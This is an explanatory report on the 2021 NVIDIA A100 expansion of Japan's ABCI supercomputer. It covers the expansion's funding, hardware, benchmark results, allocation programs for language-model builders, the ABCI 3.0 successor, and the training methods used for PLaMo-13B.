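# ABCI 2.0: the 2021 NVIDIA A100 expansion of Japan's public AI supercomputer

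## Why Japan expanded ABCI, and what it cost: the government and procurement papers

The AI Bridging Cloud Infrastructure (ABCI) is a supercomputer for artificial intelligence in Kashiwa, north-east of Tokyo. It belongs to the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), a Japanese public research body, which sells computing time on it as a cloud service to companies, universities and public institutions. AIST dates the start of full operation to 1 August 2018. In May 2021 it added 120 servers with 960 NVIDIA A100 chips and called the enlarged machine ABCI 2.0. From 2023, developers of Japanese language models could reserve large blocks of the new servers. A successor, ABCI 3.0, went into service in fiscal 2024, according to AIST's annual business report (*事業報告書*) for that year.

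### Some terms

Most of the arithmetic in ABCI happens in GPUs (graphics processing units), chips first designed to draw images on a screen. AI developers adopted them because training a neural network, like drawing an image, requires doing the same simple calculation on many numbers at once. Each server in ABCI, called a node, has its own processors, memory and GPUs, and a fast network joins the nodes so that many can work on one job. The original ABCI has 1,088 "V nodes", each with four NVIDIA V100 GPUs. The 2021 expansion added 120 "A nodes", each with eight A100 GPUs.

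Makers state the speed of supercomputers in petaflops. One petaflops is a thousand trillion arithmetic operations per second, but the figure means little without the number format. A computer can store a number in 64 bits (double precision), 32 bits (single) or 16 bits (half). Shorter numbers are less exact, but a chip can process more of them per second. Conventional simulation mostly needs double precision, while much of AI training can run in half precision. *「AI橋渡しクラウド（ABCI）」でAIの社会実装を加速*, a September 2019 customer case study by Fujitsu, which built ABCI, puts the original system at 37 petaflops in double precision and 550 in half precision.

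A language model's parameters are the adjustable numbers inside its neural network, and a large model has billions of them. A token is the unit of text that a model processes and produces, usually a word or a fragment of one. Pre-training is the first and normally the most expensive stage of building a model. The network predicts each next token in a huge body of text, and a training program adjusts the parameters after every batch to reduce the errors.

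### A computer for companies to rent

AIST is an unusual organization to run a supercomputer. Its legal mandate is to raise the level of industrial technology and spread the results, and its work under the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) includes geological surveys and measurement standards. "Bridging", the B in ABCI, is the institute's word for moving research into commercial use.

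In Fujitsu's case study, Hirotaka Ogawa, who led the AI cloud team at AIST, cited a 2018 survey by Japan's Information-technology Promotion Agency. About a tenth of companies had adopted AI, trials included, while eight in ten wanted to work on it. Ogawa said these companies lacked computing facilities because Japanese data-centre operators could not predict demand, and most held back from large investments. AIST built ABCI to fill the gap, as part of a METI programme for global AI research centres. This is the standard argument for a public facility where private supply is missing, and Ogawa made it while his team was running ABCI.

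AIST had little experience running a public supercomputer. It had operated a medium-sized predecessor, the AIST AI Cloud, since April 2017, but only for its own staff and joint research partners. Ogawa said that AIST, unlike a university computing centre, had no organisation dedicated to running supercomputers, and that serving thousands of users from industry, academia and government was new to it. The schedule was also short. Fujitsu won the order in September 2017, builders finished the data centre in January 2018, the machine was complete in June, and the paid service opened in August after a month of trials.

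Conventional research supercomputers, such as Japan's flagship machine Fugaku, allocate time mainly by reviewing proposals. *「富岳」・HPCIの利用制度と利用状況* (2022), a set of slides from the foundation RIST, shows about 40 percent of Fugaku's capacity reserved for general use, mainly academic, and about 10 percent for industry. Large projects apply in calls that open twice a year. Smaller ones can apply at any time, though reviewers consider one class of them only four times a year. Some categories offer paid access.

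ABCI works more like a commercial cloud. AIST's *共同研究等に基づく共用高性能計算機ABCI利用約款* (2020), the terms of use for research partners, distinguishes two ways for outside organisations to use the machine. They can work with an AIST research unit under a joint research contract or similar agreement, or they can register and pay a fee corresponding to "ABCI points", the prepaid units for computing time. The second option doesn't require a scientific collaboration with AIST. The difference from Fugaku is one of degree, since Fugaku also has paying users and ABCI has awarded some computing time through contests. One AIST programme gave the winning research group every node of the machine for up to 24 hours.

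The commercial purpose also led AIST to choose off-the-shelf components, so that companies could bring the software they already used in-house and the service could be fairly cheap. Because customers would reach the machine over the internet, the institute published a white paper setting out which security responsibilities were its own and which were the user's. Firms could check the paper against their internal rules before sending data to Kashiwa.

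### The case METI made in 2019

In December 2019, sixteen months after ABCI opened, METI argued for enlarging it in a slide dated 16 December in *研究環境整備* (2019), a briefing on research facilities. More than 1,000 people, mostly from companies, were using the machine. Demand had exceeded expectations, and long waits were interfering with normal use. METI considered it certain that demand would exceed capacity by 2021. It also said that individual jobs in advanced trials of AI applications on large data sets needed at least twice the existing processing power. It therefore planned to bring the combined capacity of the old and new parts to about twice that of the existing machine, and to add fast storage.

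All the reports of queues come from parties with a stake in the expansion. AIST's launch notice, *Large-scale AI cloud computing system “ABCI” upgraded to “ABCI 2.0”* (2021), repeats the point about long waits and unexpectedly high demand. In *ABCI 2.0* (2021), a technical report by AIST staff, Takizawa, Tanimura, Nakada and colleagues write that the system ran short of both computing capacity and input/output performance, the speed at which it could read and write data. That fits METI's request for storage as well as processors. Neither METI nor the launch notice gives the length of the waits.

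The user figures are loose too. Fujitsu's case study of September 2019 counts about 100 projects and roughly 1,000 users. METI has "more than 1,000" three months later. Fujitsu (2020), in the press release on its order for the expansion, still has more than 1,000 users, now as a total since the launch. A number that stands still for fourteen months was probably copied from one document to the next, and it is weak support for the rapid growth that METI described. (It doesn't refute the growth either.)

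METI also cited as a success that a Japanese company had used ABCI to reach the world's fastest computing speed in deep learning. The slide does not name the company. Fujitsu's case study reports that Fujitsu Laboratories trained an image-recognition network on ABCI in the shortest time in the world, according to Fujitsu's own survey of March 2019. If METI meant this result, it shows that the machine was fast, but it is little evidence of demand among ordinary Japanese firms, because Fujitsu built ABCI and Fujitsu Laboratories was its research arm.

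The slide then gives a target for ABCI of at least 500 projects and at least 5,000 users from Japanese industry, universities and government within two years of the expansion's completion. Both figures are five times the 2019 counts.

The target of 5,000 users looks odd given the planned capacity. With five times the users and twice the computing power, the average user would have two fifths of what a user had in 2019, when queues were already a problem. METI may have expected most new users to run small jobs, which is plausible for a programme meant to attract beginners, but it does not say so. Nor does it say whether 5,000 meant active users at one time or everyone who had ever held an account. The number of users is also a poor measure of how heavily the machine is used, because one team training a large language model can fill dozens of nodes for weeks while adding only a few people to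 the total.

The two years ended in May 2023. No later count of projects or users was found, so it is unknown whether AIST met the target. The institute's yearly performance evaluations are the most likely place to find one.

### From the budget to the opening

The money came from Japan's supplementary budget for fiscal 2019, which added spending to the regular budget during the year. METI's slide shows a 2.0 billion yen subsidy to AIST at a rate of ten tenths, meaning the state would cover all eligible costs.

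Fujitsu announced the order on 13 November 2020, eleven months after the slide. It described the expansion, then called the "AI Bridging Green Cloud Infrastructure", as a new system to be added to ABCI. The system would have 120 servers, each with two Intel processors and eight A100 GPUs, plus 11.2 petabytes of storage (a petabyte is a million gigabytes) that could work together with the existing storage. Fujitsu said AIST chose it because of its results with the first ABCI and the strength of its proposal. The new equipment would go into the existing data-centre building at Kashiwa and start operating in fiscal 2021, which began in April 2021.

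It did so on 10 May 2021 at 1 p.m. By then the "Green" name was no longer in use. Takizawa and colleagues state that ABCI 2.0 is the name of the whole system, including the old nodes, and AIST has run the two parts as one service from the start. Some later tables still cause confusion by applying the name to the added nodes alone.

METI had expected demand to exceed supply by 2021, the year the expansion opened. AIST puts the increase in peak speed at 1.5 to 3 times, depending on the number format, so the expansion delivered the promised doubling only for some formats.

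### What it cost

The only figure found for the expansion as a whole is the 2.0 billion yen on METI's slide, about 18 million US dollars at the exchange rate in Fujitsu's press release. This is an appropriation, a sum the government planned to make available before AIST had placed any order. Fujitsu's announcement does not include the contract price, which may have been lower than 2.0 billion yen. It may also have been higher if AIST added money from another source, which a subsidy covering all eligible costs does not rule out.

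Japanese public bodies publish lists of the contracts they award, but a list of AIST's computer-service contracts for 2020, on the website of the Prime Minister's Office of Japan, does not include the expansion order. A purchase of servers would more likely be listed under goods than services. The award notice was not found, and the contract price remains unknown.

The appropriation of 2.0 billion yen works out to about 2.1 million yen for each of the 960 GPUs, a figure that gives a sense of scale but little else. The same money also had to cover the 120 servers, with their processors and memory, as well as the network and 11.2 petabytes of storage, so the GPUs themselves must have taken only part of it. The appropriation also may not be the full price.

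The service lists give some idea of what it costs to run such a machine. In February 2020 AIST awarded Fujitsu a 719.7 million yen contract to maintain and operate a "large-scale, power-saving cloud platform" for AI processing. A similar contract for 599.1 million yen followed in February 2021, according to the Cabinet Secretariat's list for that year. AIST awarded both without competitive bidding.

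Neither entry names ABCI, but it is fairly safe to assume that both refer to it. The description fits, Fujitsu built ABCI, and AIST's Kashiwa centre signed the second contract. The most likely alternative, the older AIST AI Cloud, is listed separately in 2020 under a 105.7 million yen contract with NEC. If each Fujitsu contract covered one year, AIST's annual upkeep cost was equal to roughly a third of the appropriation for the expansion. Both contracts predate the opening of the A nodes, and the entries do not show whether the second contract covered them.

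Some smaller items also carry ABCI's name. AIST paid Fujitsu 21.4 million yen in August 2020 to extend the service that gives a customer exclusive use of nodes, and 41.0 million yen in November 2021 to add functions to the user portal. These are running or software costs and should not be counted in the purchase price of the expansion.

The price of the first ABCI would help to show whether the 2021 servers were a bargain, but no budget figure from AIST or the government turned up. Fujitsu's case study says that AIST published a ceiling price for the original tender and gave higher marks to bidders who offered more within it, but doesn't give the sum. Even a total for the first project would need careful comparison, because it might include the new data centre that came with it, whereas the A nodes went into an existing one.

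## What the A100 servers added: specifications and measured performance

AIST bought far fewer servers for the 2021 expansion than for the original system, but each was much larger. The comparison below uses the hardware lists in ABCI's user guide. Both kinds of server stayed in service until 31 October 2024.

| | A node | V node |
|---|---|---|
| Number of nodes | 120 | 1,088 |
| GPUs | 8 NVIDIA A100 | 4 NVIDIA V100 |
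| GPU memory | 320 GB (8 × 40) | 64 GB (4 × 16) |
| Main memory | 512 GB | 384 GB |
| Processors | 2 Intel Xeon Platinum 8360Y, 36 cores each | 2 Intel Xeon Gold 6148, 20 cores each |
| Local disk | 4.0 TB flash (2 × 2.0) | 1.6 TB flash |
| Network links | 4 InfiniBand links of 200 gigabits per second | 2 InfiniBand links of 100 gigabits per second |

GPU memory matters most for large models, because a GPU computes quickly only on data in its own memory. The A100 also reads that memory faster than the V100, at 1,555 gigabytes per second compared with 900, according to ALCF (2021), the supercomputing facility at the US Argonne National Laboratory. The direct links between GPUs in one server doubled in speed, from 300 to 600 gigabytes per second. In an A node these links run through a switch that joins all eight GPUs.

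### The network

When hundreds of GPUs train one model, developers usually give each GPU, or each small group of GPUs, a copy of the model and a different share of the training text. After every batch, the copies must combine their gradients, the numbers used to adjust each parameter. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the gradients take up 26 gigabytes at 16 bits each. Sending them once took more than a second from a V node, which could send at most 25 gigabytes per second, and about a quarter of a second from an A node, which could send 100. GPUs can do some other work during the transfer, but they often have to wait.

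The network's layout also affects performance. With full-bisection bandwidth, every node in one half of the network can send to a partner in the other half at full speed simultaneously. For the A nodes, that meant 60 servers sending 800 gigabits per second each, or 48 terabits per second in total. ABCI's web page on its computing resources lists full-bisection bandwidth across all 120 A nodes, but only within a rack for the V nodes. A large job on the V nodes therefore had to share narrower links between racks. A few crowded links could slow the whole job, because no copy of the model can start the next batch until the gradients have arrived.

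The connection between the old and new parts was even narrower. In a July 2021 workshop talk also titled *ABCI 2.0*, Ryousei Takano of AIST showed 40 links of 100 gigabits per second joining them, a twelfth of the bandwidth among the A nodes. The two parts also ran different operating systems. In *ABCIミニキャンプ ABCIの使い方・お役立ち情報* (2021), slides for a training event two days after the opening, AIST told users to set up their software again for the A nodes. A developer training a large model would have had little reason to combine the two kinds of node in one job.

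The new network also supported SHARP, which reduces traffic by having the switches add up gradients on the way. SHARP wasn't ready at the opening. AIST warned that a routing problem was limiting its performance and planned a fix for June.

### Peak speed and the threefold gain

The user guide gives the totals behind AIST's "1.5 to 3 times", in petaflops:

| Number format | Before | Added | After | Increase |
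|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half precision (16 bits) | 550.6 | 300.8 | 851.5 | 1.55 times |
| Single precision (32 bits) | 75.0 | 151.0 | 226.0 | 3.0 times |
| Double precision (64 bits) | 37.2 | 19.3 | 56.6 | 1.52 times |

The figures in the single-precision row are not directly comparable. AIST's total of 151 petaflops appears to use the A100's rating in the TF32 format, not in ordinary single precision. NVIDIA's data sheet lists 156 teraflops (trillion operations per second) per GPU in TF32, or 149.8 petaflops for 960 GPUs. The small remainder presumably comes from the Intel processors. In ordinary single precision, the data sheet lists 19.5 teraflops per GPU, or 18.7 petaflops for all 960, about an eighth of AIST's total.

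TF32 is a faster way for the A100 to multiply single-precision numbers. It keeps their range but rounds them to roughly the precision of half-precision numbers before multiplying. This lets the chip use its Tensor Cores, circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. The V100's Tensor Cores do not support TF32. In ordinary single precision on both chips, and including the CPUs, the upgrade raised the total from 75 to about 95 petaflops. That gain of a little over a quarter is below even the lower end of AIST's range.

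AIST did disclose the substitution in some places. Takano's table and a 2022 AIST poster both label the row "FP32/TF32". The launch notice, the document most outsiders would have read, uses only the term "single precision".

For someone training large networks, the 1.55-fold gain in half precision is a better guide than TF32 performance. V100 users who could accept less exact arithmetic already had half precision, which is much faster on that chip than single precision. The half-precision figure also agrees with the data sheet, since 960 GPUs at 312 teraflops each give 299.5 petaflops. TF32 still has some value as a measure, because developers with 32-bit training code could use the faster circuits with little or no rewriting.

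The double-precision gain is also real, but AIST based it on the A100's Tensor Core figure of 19.5 teraflops. The chip reaches only 9.7 without the Tensor Cores, and only programs that do a lot of matrix multiplication benefit from them. Using them here doesn't reduce precision, since NVIDIA describes their double-precision instructions as compliant with the standard for 64-bit arithmetic.

The training slides give the largest TF32 speedup, showing an A node as 18 times as fast as a V node for "FP32/TF32" training. The ratio is about 2.5 in ordinary single precision and 5 in half precision.

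The upgrade met METI's goal of doubling capacity only with TF32 or with sparsity, another optional A100 feature that doubles nominal speed by skipping numbers developers have set to zero. Takano's table includes a half-precision total with sparsity that is 2.09 times the old total. Networks need special preparation to use sparsity, so this figure is a poor measure of general capacity.

Demand had grown faster than the official papers showed. Takano counted about 2,500 users and 360 projects in a chart that runs to January 2021, compared with roughly 1,000 users and 100 projects in 2019. The number of users had more than doubled before the first A node opened.

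### Measured speed in training

Peak figures are calculated as if every arithmetic circuit were always busy, which never happens in practice. AIST tested the nodes by training ResNet-50, an image-recognition network widely used as a benchmark. In Takano's results, one A100 processed 772 images per second and one V100 processed 362, a ratio of 2.1. An A node processed 6,103 images per second and a V node 1,435, a ratio of slightly more than 4. The technical report *ABCI 2.0*, by Takizawa and colleagues, gives the node ratio as 4.1.

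Takano's chart labels both runs as single precision. NVIDIA's version of PyTorch, the training software in the test, used TF32 by default on the A100 at that time, so the new chips probably used it. If so, they were only twice as fast as the older chips in the test, despite having ten times the peak speed. Much of the work in such a network is moving data in and out of memory, which the A100 does only 1.7 times as fast.

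The A nodes' advantage shrank further when training ran on several nodes. Sixteen V nodes cut the training time from 24.2 hours to 1.7, about 14 times faster than one node. Sixteen A nodes cut it from 5.9 hours to 0.6, or about 10 times. Takano acknowledged that scaling on the A nodes had room to improve, and called the evaluation preliminary. One likely reason for the weaker scaling is that faster GPUs finish each batch sooner and so spend a larger share of their time exchanging gradients. An A node also had slightly less network bandwidth per unit of half-precision speed than a V node. ResNet-50 is far smaller than a large language model, so these results are weak evidence of how well the A nodes would handle one.

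No result for the A nodes was found in MLPerf, the main industry benchmark for AI training. The records AIST cites in its papers on the upgrade were all set on the V100 system. They include a 70-second ResNet-50 run and two November 2020 scientific tests that Fujitsu ran on half of the original machine.

### Linpack and the TOP500 list

The TOP500 list ranks the world's supercomputers by Linpack, a program that solves a very large set of simultaneous equations in double precision. According to a Fujitsu release on the first ABCI, carried by ACN Newswire, Linpack easily produces results close to a machine's peak. The V nodes alone reached 19.88 petaflops and the A nodes 11.48, each about 60 percent of peak. Together they reached 22.2 petaflops, far less than the sum. TOP500 lists a peak of 54.3 petaflops for the combined machine, so the combined run reached 41 percent of peak.

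The TOP500 result covers both the original system and the added A nodes, although the entry names only the new server model and the A100. Its 504,000 cores equal the original system's 391,680 plus 112,320 for the A nodes, counting each GPU's computing blocks as cores, as the original system's entry does.

Adding 120 A100 servers raised the Linpack score by only 12 percent, possibly because the slower V nodes held them back. Linpack spreads one problem over the whole machine, and if every node gets an equal share, the faster nodes wait for the slower ones. If all 1,208 nodes had worked at the pace of a V node, the total would have been 22.1 petaflops, almost exactly the actual result. AIST's documents don't explain the figure, so the match could be a coincidence. The narrow link between the two parts may also have contributed.

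The A nodes performed normally when measured by themselves. The University of Tokyo's Aquarius system used the same server model, with the same processors and GPUs. It reached 4.42 petaflops in TOP500's June 2021 list of energy-efficient machines (TOP500, 2021), or about 98 teraflops per server, compared with 96 for ABCI's A nodes.

ABCI 2.0 almost certainly ranked 12th in the world in June 2021. Its 22.21 petaflops falls between the 22.40 and 22.12 petaflops of the 11th and 13th machines on a companion list from TOP500 (2021). It had fallen to 24th by what appears to be the June 2023 list, as copied on the Russian site Parallel.ru.

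That copy also lists a power draw of 1,600 kilowatts, which works out to about 13.9 gigaflops (billion operations per second) per watt. The user guide lists 14.4 for the V nodes alone and 21.9 for the A nodes. The new servers therefore did about 50% more computation for the same electricity, which the combined score doesn't show. Aquarius did slightly better than the A nodes, at 24.1.

Linpack is a limited guide to AI training performance. It shows that the servers and network can sustain a very large calculation, and like neural network training, it consists mostly of matrix multiplication. But it uses 64-bit numbers, while most training uses 16-bit ones, and it doesn't test how fast a machine can read training data. A closer measure is FLOP efficiency, the share of a GPU's peak speed that a training run achieves.

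### Storage

The storage came into use on 7 April 2021, about a month before the A nodes, according to a service notice from ABCI (2021). AIST added 10.8 petabytes of hard disk storage for users' project data and about 0.4 petabytes of faster flash storage, which add up to the 11.2 petabytes in Fujitsu's order.

According to AIST's launch notice, the theoretical read and write speed roughly doubled. The "effective" speeds Takano gave rose more, with the old storage providing 90 gigabytes per second and the new storage adding another 180. Takano's slides do not include AIST's method for arriving at these figures. To use the A nodes, existing customers had to put their data in the new project area or their home directories, because the A nodes could not read the old project directories.

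Later documents give two storage totals that seem to contradict each other, and neither is the amount the 2021 expansion added. ABCI's web page lists 47 petabytes, about 34 in the old and new file systems and 13 in cloud storage, a separate service that users could also reach from outside the machine. The final user guide lists only 24.6 petabytes. It still counts the cloud storage but no longer includes the original file systems.

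### How large a model fits

The larger GPU memory helped language-model developers more than one would expect from the peak figures. A common rule of thumb is that training needs 16 bytes of memory per parameter. Two bytes hold the parameter itself (its "weight") and two hold its gradient. The other twelve hold the optimizer state, which is a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages that the training program uses to decide how far to change the weight.

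By this rule, a 13-billion-parameter model needs about 208 GB. One A node can hold that, since its eight GPUs have 320 GB in total. A V node has 64 GB, so the same model needs four of them, and its parts must then communicate over the slower network between servers. A model with 175 billion parameters, the size of OpenAI's GPT-3, needs about 2.8 terabytes, which takes at least nine A nodes or 44 V nodes.

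These are minimums, because training also needs memory for the intermediate results of each batch. The amount grows with the length of the texts and the number each GPU handles at once. The 13-billion-parameter model leaves around 15 GB free on each GPU of a single A node, but only 3 or 4 GB on each GPU of four V nodes. Nine A nodes holding the 175-billion-parameter model would be similarly tight, so in practice a developer would reserve more.

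## How AIST allotted the A100 servers to language-model builders: the program rules

ABCI users normally submit jobs to a queue, and scheduling software starts each job when enough nodes are free. To keep waits short, AIST capped the size and length of jobs, more tightly on the A nodes than on the older V nodes. The *Job Execution* chapter of the ABCI user guide lists the limits in force when the nodes closed in 2024, which may differ from those of mid-2023.

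| | A nodes | V nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Most nodes in one queued job | 64 | 512 |
| Longest queued job | 72 hours | 168 hours |
| Most node-hours in one queued job | 2,304 | 43,008 |
| Most nodes in one reservation | 30 | 272 |
| Longest reservation | 30 days | 30 days |
| Most node-hours in one reservation | 6,912 | 45,696 |

AIST limited each job's node-hours (the number of nodes multiplied by the hours they ran), so a job on 64 A nodes could run for at most 36 hours. Customers could avoid the queue by reserving nodes at one and a half times the price. AIST reserved no more than 30 A nodes at a time across all customers, and a reservation of all 30 could last at most nine days.

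These limits made large training runs slow and awkward, but not impossible. Developers regularly save a model's state in a "checkpoint" and can resume from it in a new job, although each new job may have to wait in the queue. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. If the GPUs ran at 40 percent of peak speed, one job of the maximum size would be just large enough to train a 13-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens. A model the size of GPT-3, trained on 300 billion tokens, would take about 38 such jobs.

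### Two rounds in 2023

AIST announced the LLM Building Support Program on 12 July 2023, according to ABCI's *News Archive*. ABCI's call for applications gave the job limits as the reason for the program. Developers of large language models could reserve 40 to 80 A nodes, or 320 to 640 GPUs, for up to 60 days. AIST promised decisions by 28 July and planned the first reservations for early August, so only teams whose projects were nearly ready could have made much use of the first round.

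The largest possible award was 115,200 node-hours, equal to 50 queued jobs of the maximum size. At 40 percent of peak speed, training the GPT-3-sized model would have used about three-quarters of that.

The second round opened on 29 August. In its call, ABCI lowered the minimum to 30 nodes (240 GPUs) and kept the maximum at 80 nodes and 60 days. If ordinary reservations were already limited to 30 nodes, the change admitted teams that wanted, for example, 35 nodes, which had been too large for the ordinary service and too small for the program. LLM-jp, an open Japanese language-model project led by the National Institute of Informatics (NII), joined the program in November 2023 to attempt a 175-billion-parameter model, according to slides by LLM-jp (2025).

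Eighty nodes were two thirds of the 120 A nodes, so two awards of that size could not run at once. While one was running, the remaining 40 nodes were too few for the largest queued job. Each award therefore took capacity from customers in the ordinary queue.

Those customers seem to have noticed. On 1 September AIST announced a promotion to encourage use of the V nodes from October to January, and on 14 September it posted a notice that the A nodes were congested. The program's first reservations were due to start about six weeks before that notice. The program probably contributed to the shortage, but demand for the A nodes may have been rising anyway.

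### What applicants had to show

Applicants began AIST's application form by stating how many nodes they wanted and for how many days. Companies also gave their number of employees and the year they were founded. Applicants then had to explain why the project was ambitious and could produce a breakthrough, and how they would pass on what they learned to researchers and the public.

Much of the form dealt with the team's ability to use the machine. Applicants described their experience with large or long runs and how far they had prepared. They had to explain how they would cope with breakdowns and give a plan for keeping the reserved nodes busy, for example by always having another job ready, since nobody else could use a reserved node that sat idle. The form had no separate question about the training data or how the applicant would pay. A review committee judged the proposals on the documents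 and its own discussion.

The questions about experience make sense given what happened when a Waseda University group tried to use all the A nodes at once. In *日本語BigBirdの構築*, a talk on building a Japanese language model, Kawahara (河原, 2024) reported that the group had 120 nodes for 24 hours and failed to finish training. The group hit errors that had not occurred in rehearsal. The software ran out of file descriptors, which programs use to keep files open, and a function for moving data from the GPUs to main memory failed. Adding nodes also sped up training less than the group had expected.

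The group later trained the model on two A nodes in two weeks, using 672 node-hours, less than a quarter of the 2,880 in the original award. The result shows how easily an inexperienced team could waste a large block of nodes. It is little evidence of how well a much larger model would run on many nodes, because this one had only 110 million parameters.

### Priority at the customer's expense

Waseda's award came from the ABCI Grand Challenge, a contest whose winners could use every node for up to a day and received their ABCI points free from AIST. Some winners used the points for language models well before the 2023 program. ABCI's list for 2021 includes Japanese-language projects on the A nodes by Fujitsu and the messaging company LINE. But a day on all 120 A nodes provided only slightly more computing than one ordinary queued job could use, so the contest suited tests of speed and scale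 better than training a large model.

The LLM Building Support Program offered much more time but no free points. According to ABCI's price list for fiscal 2023, a point cost 220 yen including tax. An A node cost 3 points an hour through the queue, or 4.5 points an hour (108 a day) if reserved.

At the reserved rate, 60 nodes for 60 days (86,400 node-hours) cost 388,800 points, or about 85.5 million yen (roughly 590,000 US dollars at the August 2023 exchange rate). That is about 124 yen per GPU per hour. The same node-hours through the queue would have cost 57 million yen, 28.5 million less. These figures assume that AIST charged the program's users its ordinary reserved rate in 2023, as it explicitly did a year later.

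Customers also carried most of the financial risk. AIST did not refund points, and any left at the end of March normally expired. Preparatory runs cost extra. Kawahara put the cost of training two smaller models on one A node at 500 and 1,000 points, but said that trial and error had roughly tripled the points used. A researcher could afford a few mistakes at 500 points, or 110,000 yen in 2023, but for a team paying 85.5 million yen, a week lost to faulty software would cost about 10 million.

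### The wider program of 2024

In March 2024 AIST opened a successor program for all types of generative models, including diffusion models, which many image generators use. According to ABCI's *Large Generative AI Development Support Program*, AIST now offered all 120 A nodes for up to 140 days. Applicants had to belong to an organisation in Japan and show that they needed many nodes for a long time. Reviewers considered academic or social impact, public benefit, the plan's feasibility and the team.

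AIST also agreed to return points for time lost to failed nodes, but not for nodes a customer left idle. It advised applicants to request spare nodes, because a job running on many nodes can stop when one fails.

AIST doubled the charge for an A node from 3 to 6 points an hour, before the surcharge for reserving it. ABCI's price page describes the increase as a correction to reflect the difference in performance. It made an A node five times as expensive as a V node, which matches the ratio of their peak speeds in half precision. Sixty nodes for 60 days now cost a company about 171 million yen. Universities and other public bodies got a third off and paid about 114 million, still a third more than the 2023 price.

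AIST accepted six proposals:

| Organisation | Project | Nodes | Days | Node-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIST | Japanese language model, by further training of an existing model | 36 | 140 | 5,040 |
| National Institute of Information and Communications Technology | Methods for building Japanese training data, and training settings to suit them | 32 | 100 | 3,200 |
| AIST | Speech and audio model | 20 | 70 | 1,400 |
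| ELYZA | Japanese language model with more knowledge and longer inputs | 40 | 70 | 2,800 |
| AIST | Image generator designed to avoid ethical problems with training data | 40 | 21 | 840 |
| RIKEN | Model for scientific research | 2 | 140 | 280 |

The awards add up to 13,560 node-days, about 80 percent of the 16,800 on offer. AIST's projects received 54 percent of the total. ELYZA, the only company, received 21 percent and would have paid about 133 million yen for it at the listed rate. That is a low share for companies on a machine meant to bring AI to industry. The list doesn't show whether reviewers rejected companies or few applied, and AIST's projects may have had company partners. Companies could still use the ordinary queue, but it was crowded, and AIST posted another congestion notice for the A nodes in July.

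### Replacement by ABCI 3.0

By then AIST had decided to close the system. It announced the closure on 1 March 2024, and the A nodes ran their last customer jobs on 31 October, less than three and a half years after they opened.

Takano, Takizawa and colleagues gave AIST's own assessment two weeks later in *ABCI 3.0* (2024). They called the first two versions of ABCI very successful, citing Japanese language models that developers had built on them, but wrote that ABCI could no longer provide enough computing to meet demand in time. ABCI's success is hard to judge from a few examples chosen by the people who ran it. Their statement about capacity is more convincing because it fits the congestion notices and the special programs, although it also helped to justify the new system.

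AIST had built ABCI partly because Japanese commercial cloud companies were holding back, but those companies had since grown, with help from government investment. For this reason too, Takano and colleagues concluded that ABCI had to shift towards difficult research serving national needs, such as "sovereign AI" (broadly, AI that a country can develop and control itself). They also wanted it to support start-ups.

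ABCI 3.0 has 766 nodes with 6,128 NVIDIA H200 GPUs. Its peak half-precision performance is 6.22 exaflops, about seven times that of all of ABCI 2.0. AIST began bringing it into use in November 2024, and according to ABCI's *Operation Status* (2025), full service started on 20 January 2025.

AIST relaxed the job limits as well. A queued job can now use 128 nodes for 168 hours, or 21,504 node-hours, according to the new system's guide, also titled *Job Execution*. Those nodes contain 1,024 GPUs, more than AIST added in the 2021 expansion.

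AIST normally lets customers reserve up to 640 nodes at once across the system, but it cut this to 96 because of congestion (ABCI, 2025), and the guide listed only 64 in August 2026. One reservation can last up to 60 days but cannot exceed 5,376 node-hours, enough for 32 nodes for a week. The old limit for A nodes allowed more node-hours, but each new node has about three times the peak speed.

### Access in 2026

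AIST charges a lower price for ABCI projects that qualify as "development acceleration use". Customers must work on advanced AI and agree to publish their results each year. They must also be public or non-profit institutions in Japan, or have public funding for the project. NII trained its LLM-jp-4 models under these terms, according to its results summary for fiscal 2025. In fiscal 2024, small and medium-sized companies could qualify without public funding, but AIST has since dropped that option. Companies that don't qualify can still use ABCI at the standard rate.

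ABCI's *Advance Notice* (2026) introduced a Frontier AI Development Support Program for the largest projects. The program requires at least 32 nodes for at least 90 consecutive days and cuts the reservation fee by 15 percent, from 270 to 229.5 points per node per day. The minimum of 32 nodes has 86 percent of the peak half-precision speed of all 120 A nodes.

The new machine ran short of capacity within seven months. In August 2025, ABCI (2025) announced that demand was far above forecast, mainly because of the public sector. AIST limited new customer groups to 2,000 points, enough to reserve one node for about a week, and suggested Japanese commercial clouds to those who needed more. On 30 September it stopped selling points for the rest of the fiscal year, which ran to March 2026.

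The service reopened on 30 April 2026, at first only to existing customers. ABCI (2026) announced a limit on additional points from the start. New groups could apply from 30 June. On 30 October, AIST announced that it was ending sales of points for fiscal 2026 too, according to the ABCI (2026) home page.

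## What developers trained on the A100 servers: PLaMo-13B, the LLM-jp trial and Swallow

Two awards under the LLM Building Support Program led to three training efforts in 2023. Preferred Networks, a Tokyo AI company, won computing time in the first round and trained PLaMo-13B, a Japanese-English model with 13 billion parameters. In the second round, AIST, which ran the program, won a joint award with NII, the Tokyo Institute of Technology (Tokyo Tech) and LLM-jp. They used the time to attempt to train a 175-billion-parameter model and to do part of the work on Swallow, a set of Japanese versions of Meta's Llama 2.

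### PLaMo-13B

Preferred Networks trained PLaMo-13B from scratch for "nearly one month" on 480 A100s, half of ABCI's total, according to the company's *PFN Releases PLaMo-13B* (2023). The training data contained 1.4 trillion tokens. About 88 percent was English, because the company wanted a model that took requests in Japanese but could also handle programming languages and search tools, which mostly rely on English.

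A 13-billion-parameter model is too big to train on one 40 GB GPU, so developers have to divide it across several. In a common method, ZeRO stage 3, each GPU permanently stores only a small share of the parameters, gradients and optimizer state. Before computing a layer, it collects the layer's missing parameters from all the other GPUs, and it discards them afterwards. With 480 GPUs in 60 servers, most of those parameters would have crossed the network between servers repeatedly in every batch.

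Preferred Networks changed the method so that each server held a complete set of parameters, divided among its eight GPUs. Each GPU could then collect the parameters it lacked from the other seven over the fast links inside the server. The servers still had to synchronise with each other, but the layer-by-layer traffic stayed off the network. This method used more memory, though the A100s had enough. Each GPU had to keep an eighth of the 26 GB of parameters, about 3.25 GB, compared with 54 MB if all 480 GPUs had shared one set.

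The engineers also rounded the parameters to far fewer than 16 bits before sending them to other GPUs, which cut that traffic to a quarter. In tests on MN-2, the company's own supercomputer, the rounding hardly changed the trained model's quality. Rewriting the code for two minor operations for the A100 saved about another 10 percent of training time.

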